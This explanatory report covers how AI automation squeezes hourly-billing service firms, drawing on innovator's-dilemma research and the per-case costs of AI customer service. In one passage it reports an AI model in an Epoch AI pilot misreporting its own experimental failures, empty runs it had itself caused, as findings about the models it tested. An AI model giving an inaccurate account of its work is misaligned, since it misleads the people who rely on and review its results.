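# AI automation and the innovator's dilemma in labour-heavy service firms

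## How does a labour-heavy service firm make money, and what does AI change?

Labour-heavy service firms, such as call centres, IT outsourcers, law firms, accountancies and consultancies, sell the working time of their staff. They charge clients more for the work than they pay staff in salaries, and keep the difference. AI can now do part of the work for less. For incumbents, meaning established firms with clients, staff and contracts to protect, this creates a version of what the business scholar Clayton Christensen called the innovator's dilemma, in which the cheaper method reduces the firm's existing sales.

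How severely the innovator's dilemma affects a firm depends on its labour model, which is how it turns paid staff time into revenue. The model covers whom the firm employs, how it organises them and how it charges for their work.

### Headcount, utilisation and rate

When a firm charges for time, its revenue is the product of four numbers: how many people it employs, how many hours it pays each of them for, the share of those hours it bills to clients (its utilisation), and the hourly rate it charges.

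A hypothetical firm employs 1,000 people and pays each for 2,000 hours a year. Utilisation is 80%, so each person bills 1,600 hours, at $50 an hour.

| | Per year | Per billed hour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $80m | $50.00 |
| Pay | $50m | $31.25 |
| Other costs | $18m | $11.25 |
| Profit | $12m | $7.50 |

The firm pays salaries whether or not it bills the hours, so profit is very sensitive to utilisation. One percentage point of utilisation is 20 hours per employee a year, or $1m of revenue across the firm, and nearly all of that revenue is profit. If utilisation falls from 80% to 68%, the firm loses its entire $12m profit.

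Firms usually grow by hiring. A hundred more people at the same rate and utilisation bring in another $8m. Some firms can raise their rates instead, as the largest American law firms recently did, but a call centre with many competitors could not. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that revenue at the hundred largest American law firms grew 13% in 2025, while billable hours at the fifty of them in a Thomson Reuters sample rose 0.1%. Hourly rates rose about 9%. The figures come from different samples and don't add up exactly, but higher rates clearly account for most of the revenue growth.

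### The staffing pyramid

The example firm's averages don't show how its staff are divided by seniority. Most professional firms have a few senior people above many junior ones, a structure known as the staffing pyramid. Maister (2004), in *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm*, gives the trade's names for the layers: "finders" bring in clients and design the projects, "minders" manage the teams, and "grinders" do the analysis.

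The high rates that senior people charge explain only part of what the partners earn. Much of the profit, Maister writes, comes from billing staff at a multiple of their salaries. The example firm bills $80,000 a year for an average employee who earns $50,000, a multiple of 1.6. The more juniors each senior can keep busy, the more of this margin goes to the partners, and the lower the average rate the client pays. A firm with too few juniors for its work ends up with seniors doing routine tasks at low rates, while quality suffers if it has too few seniors.

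How many juniors a firm can use for each senior depends on what its clients want. Maister compares routine work to a pharmacy, where the client knows it needs aspirin and asks for the best price. A firm doing this work charges low fees and makes its money by using as little senior time as possible, relying instead on juniors, templates and standard procedures. At the other extreme is the "brain surgeon", whom clients hire for a problem nobody has solved before and who can delegate little of the work. Maister thought brain surgery accounted for a very small share of the fees in any profession.

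Most firms also put their new recruits on routine work, where they learn the trade and hope for promotion. James O'Dowd, who runs the firm Patrick Morgan, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026) that AI is removing this layer of research, first drafts, testing and reconciliation, which used to take juniors hours. His article is opinion and offers no figures, but the mechanism follows from Maister's account. A pharmacy practice has always wanted time-saving tools, and AI is a very good one, but it largely saves the junior time on which the firm earned its margin.

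### The wage gap

Offshore outsourcers also earn a margin from the difference in wages between countries. Kashish, who follows company results for the Indian broker Zerodha, says India's IT services companies take work that costs $150 an hour in New York, give it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keep the difference. Companies grew by adding engineers. The listed companies built an export industry of more than $250 billion this way, and the largest employ about two million people in total.

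The example firm's $50 rate would be a third of that New York price, so the client could save a lot and the firm could still make a profit. But this advantage comes from lower wages. An AI agent costs about the same to run everywhere, so on any task an agent can do well, an Indian outsourcer loses most of its advantage over an American one, or over the client's own IT department.

### Hourly, fixed and outcome pricing

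Hourly pricing means charging for time spent. IT firms call it time and materials, and lawyers call it the billable hour. If the job takes longer than expected, the client pays for the overrun.

Under fixed pricing, the firm charges an agreed sum for a defined piece of work, however long it takes. It therefore bears the cost of any overrun and keeps the savings from working faster, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

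Outcome pricing ties the fee to results, such as the number of customer queries resolved. The firm then carries the risk that the work fails as well as the risk that it takes too long.

Actual contracts don't fit neatly into these categories. Kashish quotes the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company, proposing to sell "service tokens". Each token would cover part of a process, such as paying a client's suppliers, and the mix of human and machine labour could change. Infosys, a larger rival, has talked of billing for a "pod", a small team that the client rents as a unit. A pod with an AI agent may have three people where an older one had ten. The pod's price no longer shows an hourly rate, but it is still closer to a price for capacity than to a price for results.

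Hourly pricing has already lost ground in IT. Cognizant, which has sales of over $20 billion, gets more than 50% of its revenue from fixed-bid and transaction-based work, according to management in *Transcript CTSHQ4 2025 Earnings Call*. On a 2026 results call, Accenture's management spoke of moving some areas towards "non-FTE commercial models", meaning prices that don't depend on the number of full-time staff assigned, according to the TickerTrends transcript. A Reuters story carried by Zerodha linked Indian IT companies' shift towards performance-based fees to clients' demands for steep price cuts.

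The choice between hourly and fixed pricing determines who benefits first when work takes less time. O'Dowd calls billing by the hour "a penalty on innovation" for a partner whose AI tool solves a client's problem in minutes. But a fixed price still ties a firm to its labour model, because the firm usually sets the price by estimating hours. A client who knows that the hours have fallen will ask for a new estimate.

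### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps and uses other software along the way. The tasks developers describe for their agents resemble back-office duties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 account of the model of that name, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, doing research on the web and drafting summaries. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

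A harder test is whether an employer would accept the results. The research group Epoch AI tested this with its own office work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that apply to Epoch's employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of these standards on average, and that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

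The agents did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, and worst at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A reviewer would have to understand the experiment to catch the mistake. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and again none reached the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

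In legal work, too, AI models can meet most of a task's requirements without meeting all of them. Zhang and colleagues report that on a benchmark from the legal-AI company Harvey, the best model met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. In a separate evaluation on the same benchmark, a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 83% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 16% of the time.

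All of these figures have changed quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, and Anthropic has since released newer models than the one that set the record. The projects lean towards 3D design, architecture and video, so the success rate is a poor guide to how AI would perform in call centres or audits. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, and this result may apply more widely. A firm therefore can't assume that AI will take its short jobs before its long ones.

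### Tasks, jobs and hours

Nearly all of this evidence is about individual tasks, and a job combines many of them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of office and freelance work and concluded that even high scores would not mean the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Anthropic's latest model is often as good as a human expert, but points out that "using a computer" is only one task among many in most jobs.

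AI can either automate a task, by doing it in place of a person, or augment it, by helping a person do it. Epoch's staff have partly automated one step, making basic charts, because a model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. For the other tasks, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in an agent's draft, so the agent augments the work at best.

Whether AI takes over a task or speeds it up can matter to the employee, but it matters less to a firm that bills by the hour. A lawyer who finishes in six hours what used to take ten has four fewer hours to bill, even though AI hasn't replaced anyone. AI can also shrink the firm without taking over a whole job. If it removes a fifth of the hours from everyone's work at the example firm, all 1,000 jobs still exist in some form, but the firm loses 320,000 billable hours, as many as 200 people used to bill. At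 $50 an hour, that is $16m of lost revenue.

### Who can automate the work

The firm itself is the first candidate to automate its services, since it knows the work and has the clients, but it may need the clients' consent to use AI. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often instruct outside lawyers to restrict their use of AI, and expect the limits to be tightest where the most is at stake. A firm can also package its expertise as software and charge for use. Yasmine Chahed and Zsuzsanna Vargha followed such projects inside the Big Four accounting firms, and reported on LSE's business blog some years ago that consultants were poorly equipped to sell a standalone product.

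An entrant, a firm new to the market with no revenue there to lose, can offer the same service with AI doing most of the work from the start. Established low-price rivals can play a similar role. In American law, standard rates run above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 elsewhere, and midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025. AI does not explain the whole shift, because clients had begun moving routine matters to cheaper firms well before generative AI.

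Finally, the client can stop buying from the firm and do the work in-house. Zhang and colleagues express this choice as a threshold. Working in-house costs a fixed amount *F* a year for people, systems and oversight, plus *c* for each unit of work, while an outside firm charges *p* per unit. In-house work is cheaper once the client needs more than *F* / (*p* − *c*) units a year. If *F* is $300,000, *c* is $20 for an hour's worth of work, and the example firm charges $50, the threshold is 10,000 hours a year. AI can lower *F* and *c*, which lowers the threshold, but it can also let the outside firm cut its price, which raises it. At a price of $35, the threshold doubles to 20,000 hours if *F* and *c* stay the same. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

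The evidence from law is mixed. Individuals are doing more of their own legal work. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a party who has no lawyer reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. Companies had not made a similar shift to in-house work by 2024, when 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside law firms, against 28.7% in 2019. Those employment figures predate the current AI agents, and they could also miss a change because in-house lawyers with good tools can take on more work without new hiring. In software, Infosys chairman Nandan Nilekani already sees the balance moving from buying towards building, according to Kashish.

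### The dilemma

An incumbent that bills by the hour loses revenue when it automates, because it has fewer hours to sell. For the example firm, a fifth less work means $16m less revenue. Its profit is only $12m, so it would make a loss unless it cut costs quickly. If it doesn't automate, it keeps the revenue only until an entrant offers the same result for less or the client brings the work in-house, and then someone else gets the gain. C. Vijayakumar, the chief executive of the Indian IT company HCLTech, has told investors that he prefers to lose revenue by automating. His company offers to show clients how much AI could save them, knowing that this means "some reduction in revenue for us".

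## Why might an established firm hold back from a cheaper way of working?

Vijayakumar's choice makes sense if HCLTech would otherwise lose the work to someone else. But established firms in other industries have often waited even when rivals were selling something cheaper, and researchers offer four main explanations. A firm's best customers may not want the cheaper offering. The offering may replace profits the firm already earns. The firm's knowledge and routines may suit only the old method. Or the managers who decide may lose from the change even if the firm gains. People often call all four "the innovator's dilemma", but they lead to different predictions about when a firm will switch.

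### Customers who don't want the cheaper product

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied computer disk-drive makers, using the specifications of every model introduced between 1975 and 1994. Most of the industry's new technologies were what he calls sustaining innovations, which improved drives in ways that existing customers valued, such as capacity. Established firms led every one of these, including a new kind of read-write head on which IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100m.

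A few of the innovations were disruptive in Christensen's sense, meaning that they were at first worse by the main customers' standards but cheaper or simpler, and they improved until they took the main market. Entrants led all of these. In disk drives, the disruptive products were physically smaller, as a comparison from 1981 shows.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
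| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 lb | 6 lb |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputer makers bought 8-inch drives and wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, so the smaller 5.25-inch drive was useless to them. Desktop computer makers, then a new and small market, liked a light drive that cost $1,000 less. Over the 1980s the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year, twice as fast as desktop users' needs, and the drives became good enough for minicomputers too.

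The earlier change from 14-inch to 8-inch drives followed the same pattern. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late. By Christensen's account, all the 14-inch makers eventually left the industry. Yet the late models performed as well as the entrants' drives, so weak engineering can't explain the delay.

Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980, later made the same mistake. Early in 1985 its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes, which the marketing staff showed to existing customers, mainly makers of desktop computers. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes, but the prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The programme manager lowered the sales forecast, and executives cancelled the project because they expected more revenue from putting the engineers on 5.25-inch products. They had judged their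 existing customers correctly, but the early buyers of 3.5-inch drives were in a different market. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, began shipping the drives in 1987, mostly for portable and other small computers, and had $113m in revenue in its first year. Seagate followed early in 1988.

*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason why incumbents don't fight back once the cheaper product improves. When an entrant moves up to more demanding customers to earn more, the incumbent can also earn more by retreating to customers who are more demanding still. A law firm following this pattern would invest in complex cases for its best clients and leave the routine ones to cheaper firms.

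Christensen doubted that cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's own sales to its new product, was the original problem. A 3.5-inch drive in a portable computer took no sales from a 5.25-inch drive in a desktop. But Seagate waited until the smaller drive was good enough for desktops, then sold it mainly to the desktop makers it already served. The fear of cannibalisation had become what Christensen called "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because by then the smaller drive did replace the larger one.

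### Profits that the new method replaces

The economist Kenneth Arrow had given a different explanation in 1962. An entrant gains the whole profit from a new method, while an incumbent gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one. This replacement effect can hold back an incumbent even when its customers are asking for the new method.

The example firm earns $12m a year. If it could cut its payroll as fast as AI reduced its billable hours, it would earn $15m, a gain of $3m a year. An entrant using the same method in competition with it would earn $6m a year, all of it gain because the entrant has no existing profit to replace. If adopting the method costs either firm the equivalent of $4m a year, which these figures leave out, the entrant will adopt it and the incumbent won't.

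Nobody at the incumbent has made a mistake here. As long as no entrant comes, the old method is the more profitable one.

### Knowledge built around the old method

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that a firm can fail at an innovation it wants and would profit from. They were writing about architectural innovation, a change in how a product's components fit together. In Christensen and colleagues' summary, such a change destroys the value of what a firm knows about the old arrangement. Much of this knowledge lies in the firm's procedures, such as who talks to whom and what they check, so people may not notice that it has gone out of date.

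Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) calls this supply-side disruption, to distinguish it from Christensen's account, in which disruption starts with customer demand. Its example is aligners, machines used to make computer chips, where the innovation was in how manufacturers put the machine together.

Jobs in a service firm depend on one another. In a law or audit office, a junior drafts, a manager corrects and a partner signs, and each reviewer learns from experience what mistakes to expect from the person below. AI makes different mistakes. It may report failed runs as a finding, as happened in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, and a reviewer used to juniors' errors might not think to look for that. A firm that gives drafting to AI may therefore also have to change how it checks work and trains reviewers. Similar ties between jobs helped delay AT&T's replacement of its telephone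 operators.

Evidence from professional firms suggests they can learn, though slowly. Chahed and Vargha, writing for LSE, saw gradual change in the Big Four accounting firms, contrary to a newspaper's prediction, based on Henderson and Clark, that established firms would fail to innovate. The firms hired sales and marketing staff, set up in-house developer teams and partnered with technology companies. But these projects predate generative AI, and they added new products without replacing much of junior staff's work.

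### Managers who would lose by the change

A change can also benefit the firm but hurt the people who have to approve it. Joseph Bower argued in 1970 that middle managers filter a company's ideas, giving some the support they need to reach the top and dropping others. A manager who would lose from a cheaper service can stop it without openly opposing it, by not putting it forward.

Pay and promotion in professional firms make this worse. Chahed and Vargha point out that the salespeople an accounting firm needs to sell software usually earn commission and don't fit the path to partnership, because they have no client relationships of their own. They also say that consultants are used to proposing only the projects most likely to bring in revenue.

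The partners' ages can matter as well. Suppose automating a practice costs its partners $1m a year for two years and then earns them an extra $1m a year for ten. The firm should go ahead, but a partner who retires after two years with no claim on later profits pays a share of the cost and receives nothing. Commissions gave Merrill Lynch's brokers a similar reason to oppose cheap online trading. Better pay rules could fix the partners' problem, but not the replacement effect, where the firm as a whole has little to gain.

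### The case for moving first

Arrow's comparison leaves out what the incumbent loses if it waits and a rival enters. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added this loss to the calculation in 1982. An incumbent may adopt a new method early to keep a rival from using it to enter the market, which economists call pre-emption.

Suppose the entrant would cut the incumbent's profit from $12m to $5m, and the incumbent can keep the entrant out by automating first.

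| $m a year, before the cost of changing over | No threat of entry | Entrant comes unless the incumbent automates |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit if it automates | 15 | 15 |
| Incumbent's profit if it doesn't | 12 | 5 |
| Incumbent's gain from automating | 3 | 10 |
| Entrant's gain from the method | 6 | 6 |

When an entrant threatens to adopt the cheaper method, the incumbent gains more from adopting it first than the entrant does, so it has the stronger reason to move. This is true whenever the incumbent would earn more as the method's only user than the two firms would earn together after entry ($15m against $11m in this example). It usually would, because competition lowers prices and so passes some of the profit to customers.

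Even an uncertain threat of entry can justify automating. If the entrant will come with probability *p* unless the incumbent automates, the incumbent's expected gain from automating is 3 + 7*p* million dollars. That exceeds the $4m cost of changing over when *p* is above one in seven, and exceeds the entrant's $6m gain when *p* is above three in seven.

But the argument depends on the incumbent being able to shut the rival out. A patent can do that, and Gilbert and Newbery had patents in mind. A service firm that rents an AI model can't stop an entrant from renting the same one. Suppose both end up using it and earn $6m each. Automating then raises the incumbent's profit only from $5m to $6m, which doesn't cover the $4m cost, so the incumbent holds back even though it knows the entrant is coming. To get the larger gain, it needs some other barrier, such as long contracts with its clients.

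Jennifer Reinganum raised a different objection in 1983, arguing that firms developing something new rarely know when they will succeed. An incumbent that outspends the entrant is sure to win in Gilbert and Newbery's model, but in Reinganum's, extra spending only makes an early success more likely.

Reinganum argues that an incumbent has less reason than an entrant to hurry a major innovation, because it already earns profits that the innovation would replace. Suppose the winner would take the whole market and earn $15m a year, while the loser would earn nothing. Both firms have the same amount at stake in winning, but until one succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning $12m a year and the entrant earns nothing. Succeeding a year sooner is therefore worth $3m to the incumbent and $15m to the entrant, so the incumbent spends less and the entrant is more likely to succeed first. Service firms can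 already buy the AI model, so the uncertain part is reorganising the work around it. The more uncertain that is, the more Reinganum's argument applies.

### How much did cannibalisation matter in disk drives?

All these forces act on a firm at once, so their effects can't be separated just by looking at which firms adopted first. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, separated them using a model of the disk-drive industry and concluded that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. An earlier draft with the same title (Igami, 2013) gives a figure of 51% and describes the method in detail.

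The data come from a trade publication that listed the world's disk-drive makers every year from 1977 to 1999. Across all changes in drive size, only about half of incumbents ever made the next generation of drives, and those that did so started roughly two years after the entrants. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, between 1981 and 1998.

Each year in the model, a firm that makes only old drives can leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to make new drives as well. A potential entrant can also pay a one-off cost to enter. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, since this determines how much of its old business an incumbent loses to its new drives. He then calculated what each firm would earn against any number of competitors. Finally, he estimated the one-off costs that best explained what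 the firms actually did.

He could then use the model to simulate the industry's history with one force removed at a time. The table gives the results from the draft. The gap is the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model with all forces present | 10.32 |
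| No cannibalisation | 5.27 |
| No pre-emption | 16.45 |
| Same one-off cost for incumbents and entrants | 51.73 |

Igami removed cannibalisation by modelling each incumbent as two independent firms, one making old drives and the other free to launch new ones. This resembles Christensen's advice to set up a separate unit. The gap fell by about half. When he removed pre-emption by having firms ignore how their choices affected rivals, the gap grew by 59%.

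The timing of adoption is also evidence of pre-emption. The estimated rate at which incumbents adopted the new drive rose to 37% a year around 1988, when demand was about to grow rapidly, and then fell to 1%. A dozen firms were already making the drive, which left too little profit for another. An incumbent that holds back late in a transition may therefore be choosing sensibly, even if it should have adopted earlier.

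The estimates of one-off costs are weaker evidence against Henderson and Clark than they first appear. On the model's scale, adopting the new drive cost incumbents 1.99 and entrants 4.60, but the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and an entrant could recover 4.00 by selling up. Igami suggests reading the remaining 0.60 as the cost of the innovation itself, in which case entrants may have been better at innovating than incumbents.

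Igami and Christensen disagree less than it seems. Igami chose these two sizes because they competed directly for desktop computers, where an incumbent had the most existing sales to lose. Christensen was more interested in portable computers, the early market for the 3.5-inch drive. A call centre that automates customer queries sells the same service to the same clients, so it is closer to Igami's case. The 57% figure doesn't apply to call centres, because it depends on how disk-drive buyers behaved. Igami's model also leaves out middle managers and customers who steer investment, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the remaining gap they explain.

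### Testing Christensen's theory

Christensen's theory began as business history. He published an article on the disk-drive industry in *Business History Review* in 1993, four years before *The Innovator's Dilemma*. *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma* (Nicholas, 2021) places his work in a period when many scholars of innovation were building theories from the histories of firms and industries. This is a reasonable way to find a theory, but the theory still needs testing in other industries, and Christensen himself wrote that none had changed as quickly and constantly as disk drives.

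The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014, and Slate (2014) summarises her main points. Seagate, supposedly a victim of disruption, was still a leader in its industry, and many of the entrants had failed. U.S. Steel had suffered more from labour problems than from the small mills that Christensen blamed. Christensen had started an investment fund based on his theory, which soon went bust, and in 2007 he predicted that the iPhone would fail. Lepore also thought the theory was circular, because its supporters could explain any firm's failure by saying that the firm hadn't disrupted itself.

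The failed predictions damage Christensen's theory more than the point about Seagate does, since a company can be late to one important product and still survive. Slate concluded that Lepore had picked her counterexamples as selectively as Christensen had picked his examples.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review). For each of 77 cases from Christensen's first two books on the subject, they asked at least one expert on the case whether it fitted four parts of the theory.

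| Part of the theory | Cases in which the experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, fitted all four parts of the theory. This is a poor result for the theory as a whole, especially as Christensen and his co-author had chosen the cases themselves. Much of it comes from the claim that incumbents improve their products beyond what customers need, which alone rules out 60 cases. But a firm can hold back from a cheaper way of working without having done that. The row on whether incumbents were able to respond is more relevant here, and in 47 cases the experts didn't dispute that they were.

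Their interviews also produced explanations that have little to do with customers or cannibalisation. American steel companies had agreed to health and pension costs they couldn't afford once trade barriers fell, which is consistent with Lepore's point about labour. In at least 30% of cases, entrants outnumbered incumbents, so an entrant was likely to find the best business model. An airline that wanted to copy its low-cost rivals would have needed different aircraft, workers and airports. One research director told them that firms with the right capabilities tend to adopt disruptive innovations while weaker firms run down their old business, and that "on average, managers make the right choices".

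Christensen and colleagues defend disruption theory mainly by testing its predictions. In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors published forecasts for six industries, and later events matched the forecasts in four. Michael Raynor, another co-author, applied the theory to the business plans of 48 ventures inside Intel without knowing how they had turned out, and predicted better than chance which had survived. Business students also made better predictions after a short lesson in the theory. These results are some evidence for the theory, but only about 10% of the ventures survived, and survival is a cruder measure than whether a venture took the market from an incumbent.

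The theory of the innovator's dilemma led to a failed prediction in the disk-drive industry, where it began. Christensen and Bower warned that companies ignoring 1.8-inch drives would lose out to new entrants, and publicly told an executive who disagreed that he was making the classic mistake. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominate the industry.

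### Does AI in services fit the definition?

Critics and supporters agree that people use "disruptive" too loosely. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, notes that it has even been applied to President Trump's cabinet. Christensen and colleagues want to reserve the word for a narrower meaning, in which the same innovation can be disruptive for one firm and sustaining for another. The internet was sustaining for mail-order retailers, because it helped them make money in the way they already did, but disruptive for shops, which couldn't use it to lower their costs in the same way.

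AI divides service firms in much the same way. It makes a fixed-price firm's existing business more profitable, at least for a time, but a firm that bills by the hour has to change its business to benefit at all.

Christensen's definition of disruption requires more than losing revenue to a new technology. The new offering must also start out worse by the main customers' standards and find its first buyers among people whom incumbents neglect. In Epoch's tests, AI agents still fell short of professional standards on complete pieces of work. A cheap AI service for routine contracts could start with clients whom large law firms would be happy to lose, which Christensen and colleagues call low-end disruption. If it started with people who would otherwise go without a lawyer, it would be new-market disruption.

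Indian IT companies' existing clients are demanding steep price cuts, so a company that listens to its best customers has good reason to automate. Seagate's customers, by contrast, showed little interest in the smaller drive. If an Indian IT company delays automating, the replacement effect is a better explanation than Christensen's theory. Law is closer to the disk-drive case, because a firm that keeps to its clients' limits on AI will be slow to develop it.

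Incumbents can also buy the same AI models as entrants and fit them into the business they already have. Christensen and colleagues call this "cramming" and use the transistor as their example. In the 1950s the American electronics company RCA put transistors into products for its existing vacuum-tube markets, while Sony used them in cheap radios for teenagers, who had not been customers before. As transistors improved, Sony moved on to televisions and eventually displaced incumbents like RCA.

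A law firm that gives its associates an AI tool but keeps its staffing pyramid and hourly rates is making a choice like RCA's. The tool may well improve the firm's work for existing clients, but it offers little protection against an entrant that builds its prices and staffing around AI, starts with clients the firm doesn't mind losing, and then improves.

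## When is it cheaper to give a service task to AI?

An entrant that builds its service around AI can undercut an established firm only if the AI does the work for less. The cost of using AI includes the vendor's price per query and the labour needed to handle cases the AI can't finish, correct its mistakes and keep the system running.

### The cost per case

A call centre's staff cost *h* for each case they handle. If an AI agent takes every case first, the centre pays *a* per case for the AI. The AI finishes a share *r* of cases alone and passes the rest to staff, which adds (1 − *r*)*h* per case. It mishandles a share *e* of all cases, and each of these costs *L* in refunds, repeat calls or lost customers. The centre also pays *F* a year to connect, test and supervise the system, or *F*/*n* per case if it handles *n* cases a year.

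Automating pays if all this comes to less than *h*:

*a* + (1 − *r*)*h* + *eL* + *F*/*n* < *h*

which is the same as

*rh* > *a* + *eL* + *F*/*n*

The left side is the staff cost the centre saves, and the right side is what the centre spends to save it. Suppose the AI costs $1 a case and finishes 60% of cases alone. It handles 2% wrongly, at a loss of $40 each, and the fixed cost is $600,000 a year. The table compares a large centre with an offshore one and a small one.

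| $ per case | Large centre: 1,000,000 cases, staff cost $6 | Offshore centre: 1,000,000 cases, staff cost $2 | Small centre: 200,000 cases, staff cost $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost saved | 3.60 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistakes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed cost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Total spent | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Gain or loss | +1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The large centre gains $1.2m a year. If only one input changed, the centre would break even with staff costs of $4 a case, a volume of about 333,000 cases a year, or an AI error rate of 5%. Staff make mistakes too, so *e* should count only the mistakes AI makes beyond the number staff would make.

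Growing wouldn't make automation save money at the offshore centre, because the AI and its mistakes alone cost $1.80 a case. Even free AI wouldn't save money there, since mistakes and fixed costs come to $1.40 a case. The AI would have to finish more cases or get fewer wrong. Even with automation, the large centre's cost is $4.80 a case, so offshore staff would still be much cheaper for a client willing to send its calls abroad.

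For a client deciding whether to automate the work itself, *h* is the price it pays the call centre. The example firm has costs of $42.50 per billed hour, so a case that costs it $6 takes about eight and a half minutes. At $50 an hour, the client pays $7.06 for that case. With the same AI, the client would save $4.24 a case and the firm would save $3.60, but the client usually has fewer cases over which to spread the fixed cost.

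### The cases left to people

The $6 figure is an average, and the AI tends to finish the easier cases. Suppose the 60% it finishes would have cost $4 each in staff time, and the other 40% cost $9 each. The average is still $6, but the centre now saves only 60% of $4, or $2.40 a case. It spends the same amount, so it gains nothing.

Handing a case from the AI to an employee adds work, because the employee has to read what the customer told the AI or ask again. A smaller team also needs proportionally more spare time to keep waits short, because it has fewer people to handle busy periods. The firm saves nothing until it pays for fewer hours or finds other work for its staff.

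A centre can raise *r* by letting the AI keep more of the doubtful cases, but this will usually raise *e* too. Once it has paid for the AI's attempt, it should let the AI finish a case only if the chance of a mistake times $40 is less than the cost of a person. That means a chance below 15% for a $6 case and below 5% for a $2 offshore case. An offshore centre should therefore pass more of its cases to people, which makes automation even less attractive there.

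### Checking the example against 2026 prices

Several vendors publish their prices for AI customer-service agents. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists $0.99 per outcome with no set-up fee. Salesforce, which agreed in June to buy Fin (formerly Intercom) for about $3.6bn (Salesforce, 2026), sells its own agents too. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, or $2 per resolution for one version. Aissist's *AI agent pricing models*, a comparison by a competing vendor, puts HubSpot's October price at $0.50 per resolution.

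A price per resolution applies only to the cases the AI finishes, so it has to be multiplied by *r* to give *a*.

| Vendor | Published price | AI cost per case at *r* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 per resolution | $0.30 |
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | $0.59 |
| Salesforce | $2 per resolution | $1.20 |
| Salesforce | $2 per conversation | $2.00 |

The example's $1 is within this range. At $2 per conversation, the large centre would save only 20 cents a case, and above $2.20 it would lose money. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, estimates that a case resolved by Salesforce's agents costs 1.4 to 2.1 times the $2 list price once data charges and handovers are included. If the agents resolve 60% of cases, that averages $1.68 to $2.52 across all the cases they attempt. Simple requests can cost much less. Salesforce also sells its agents by the action, and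 in its own illustration, answering a customer who asks where an order is costs $0.20.

The definition of a billable outcome matters as much as its price. Fin bills for a resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes customers who believe a wrong answer or give up. A centre that calculates *r* from its invoices may be counting some of these failures as successes. Fin also charges for some cases that it hands to a person, if the client has set up the procedure to end that way, and these still need staff time.

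A 60% success rate is plausible but not assured. Coval's *Voice AI 2026*, a vendor's report, says voice agents succeeded 95% of the time in demonstrations in 2025 but only 62% with real customers. Both *r* and *e* will vary with the type of query, so a centre needs to measure them on its own cases.

### Trials of AI as an assistant

Unlike most company announcements, such as those of the payments firm Klarna, field experiments compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. In the best-known customer service study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, an AI system suggested replies to support agents, who decided what to send. This is augmentation, since a person still handled every case.

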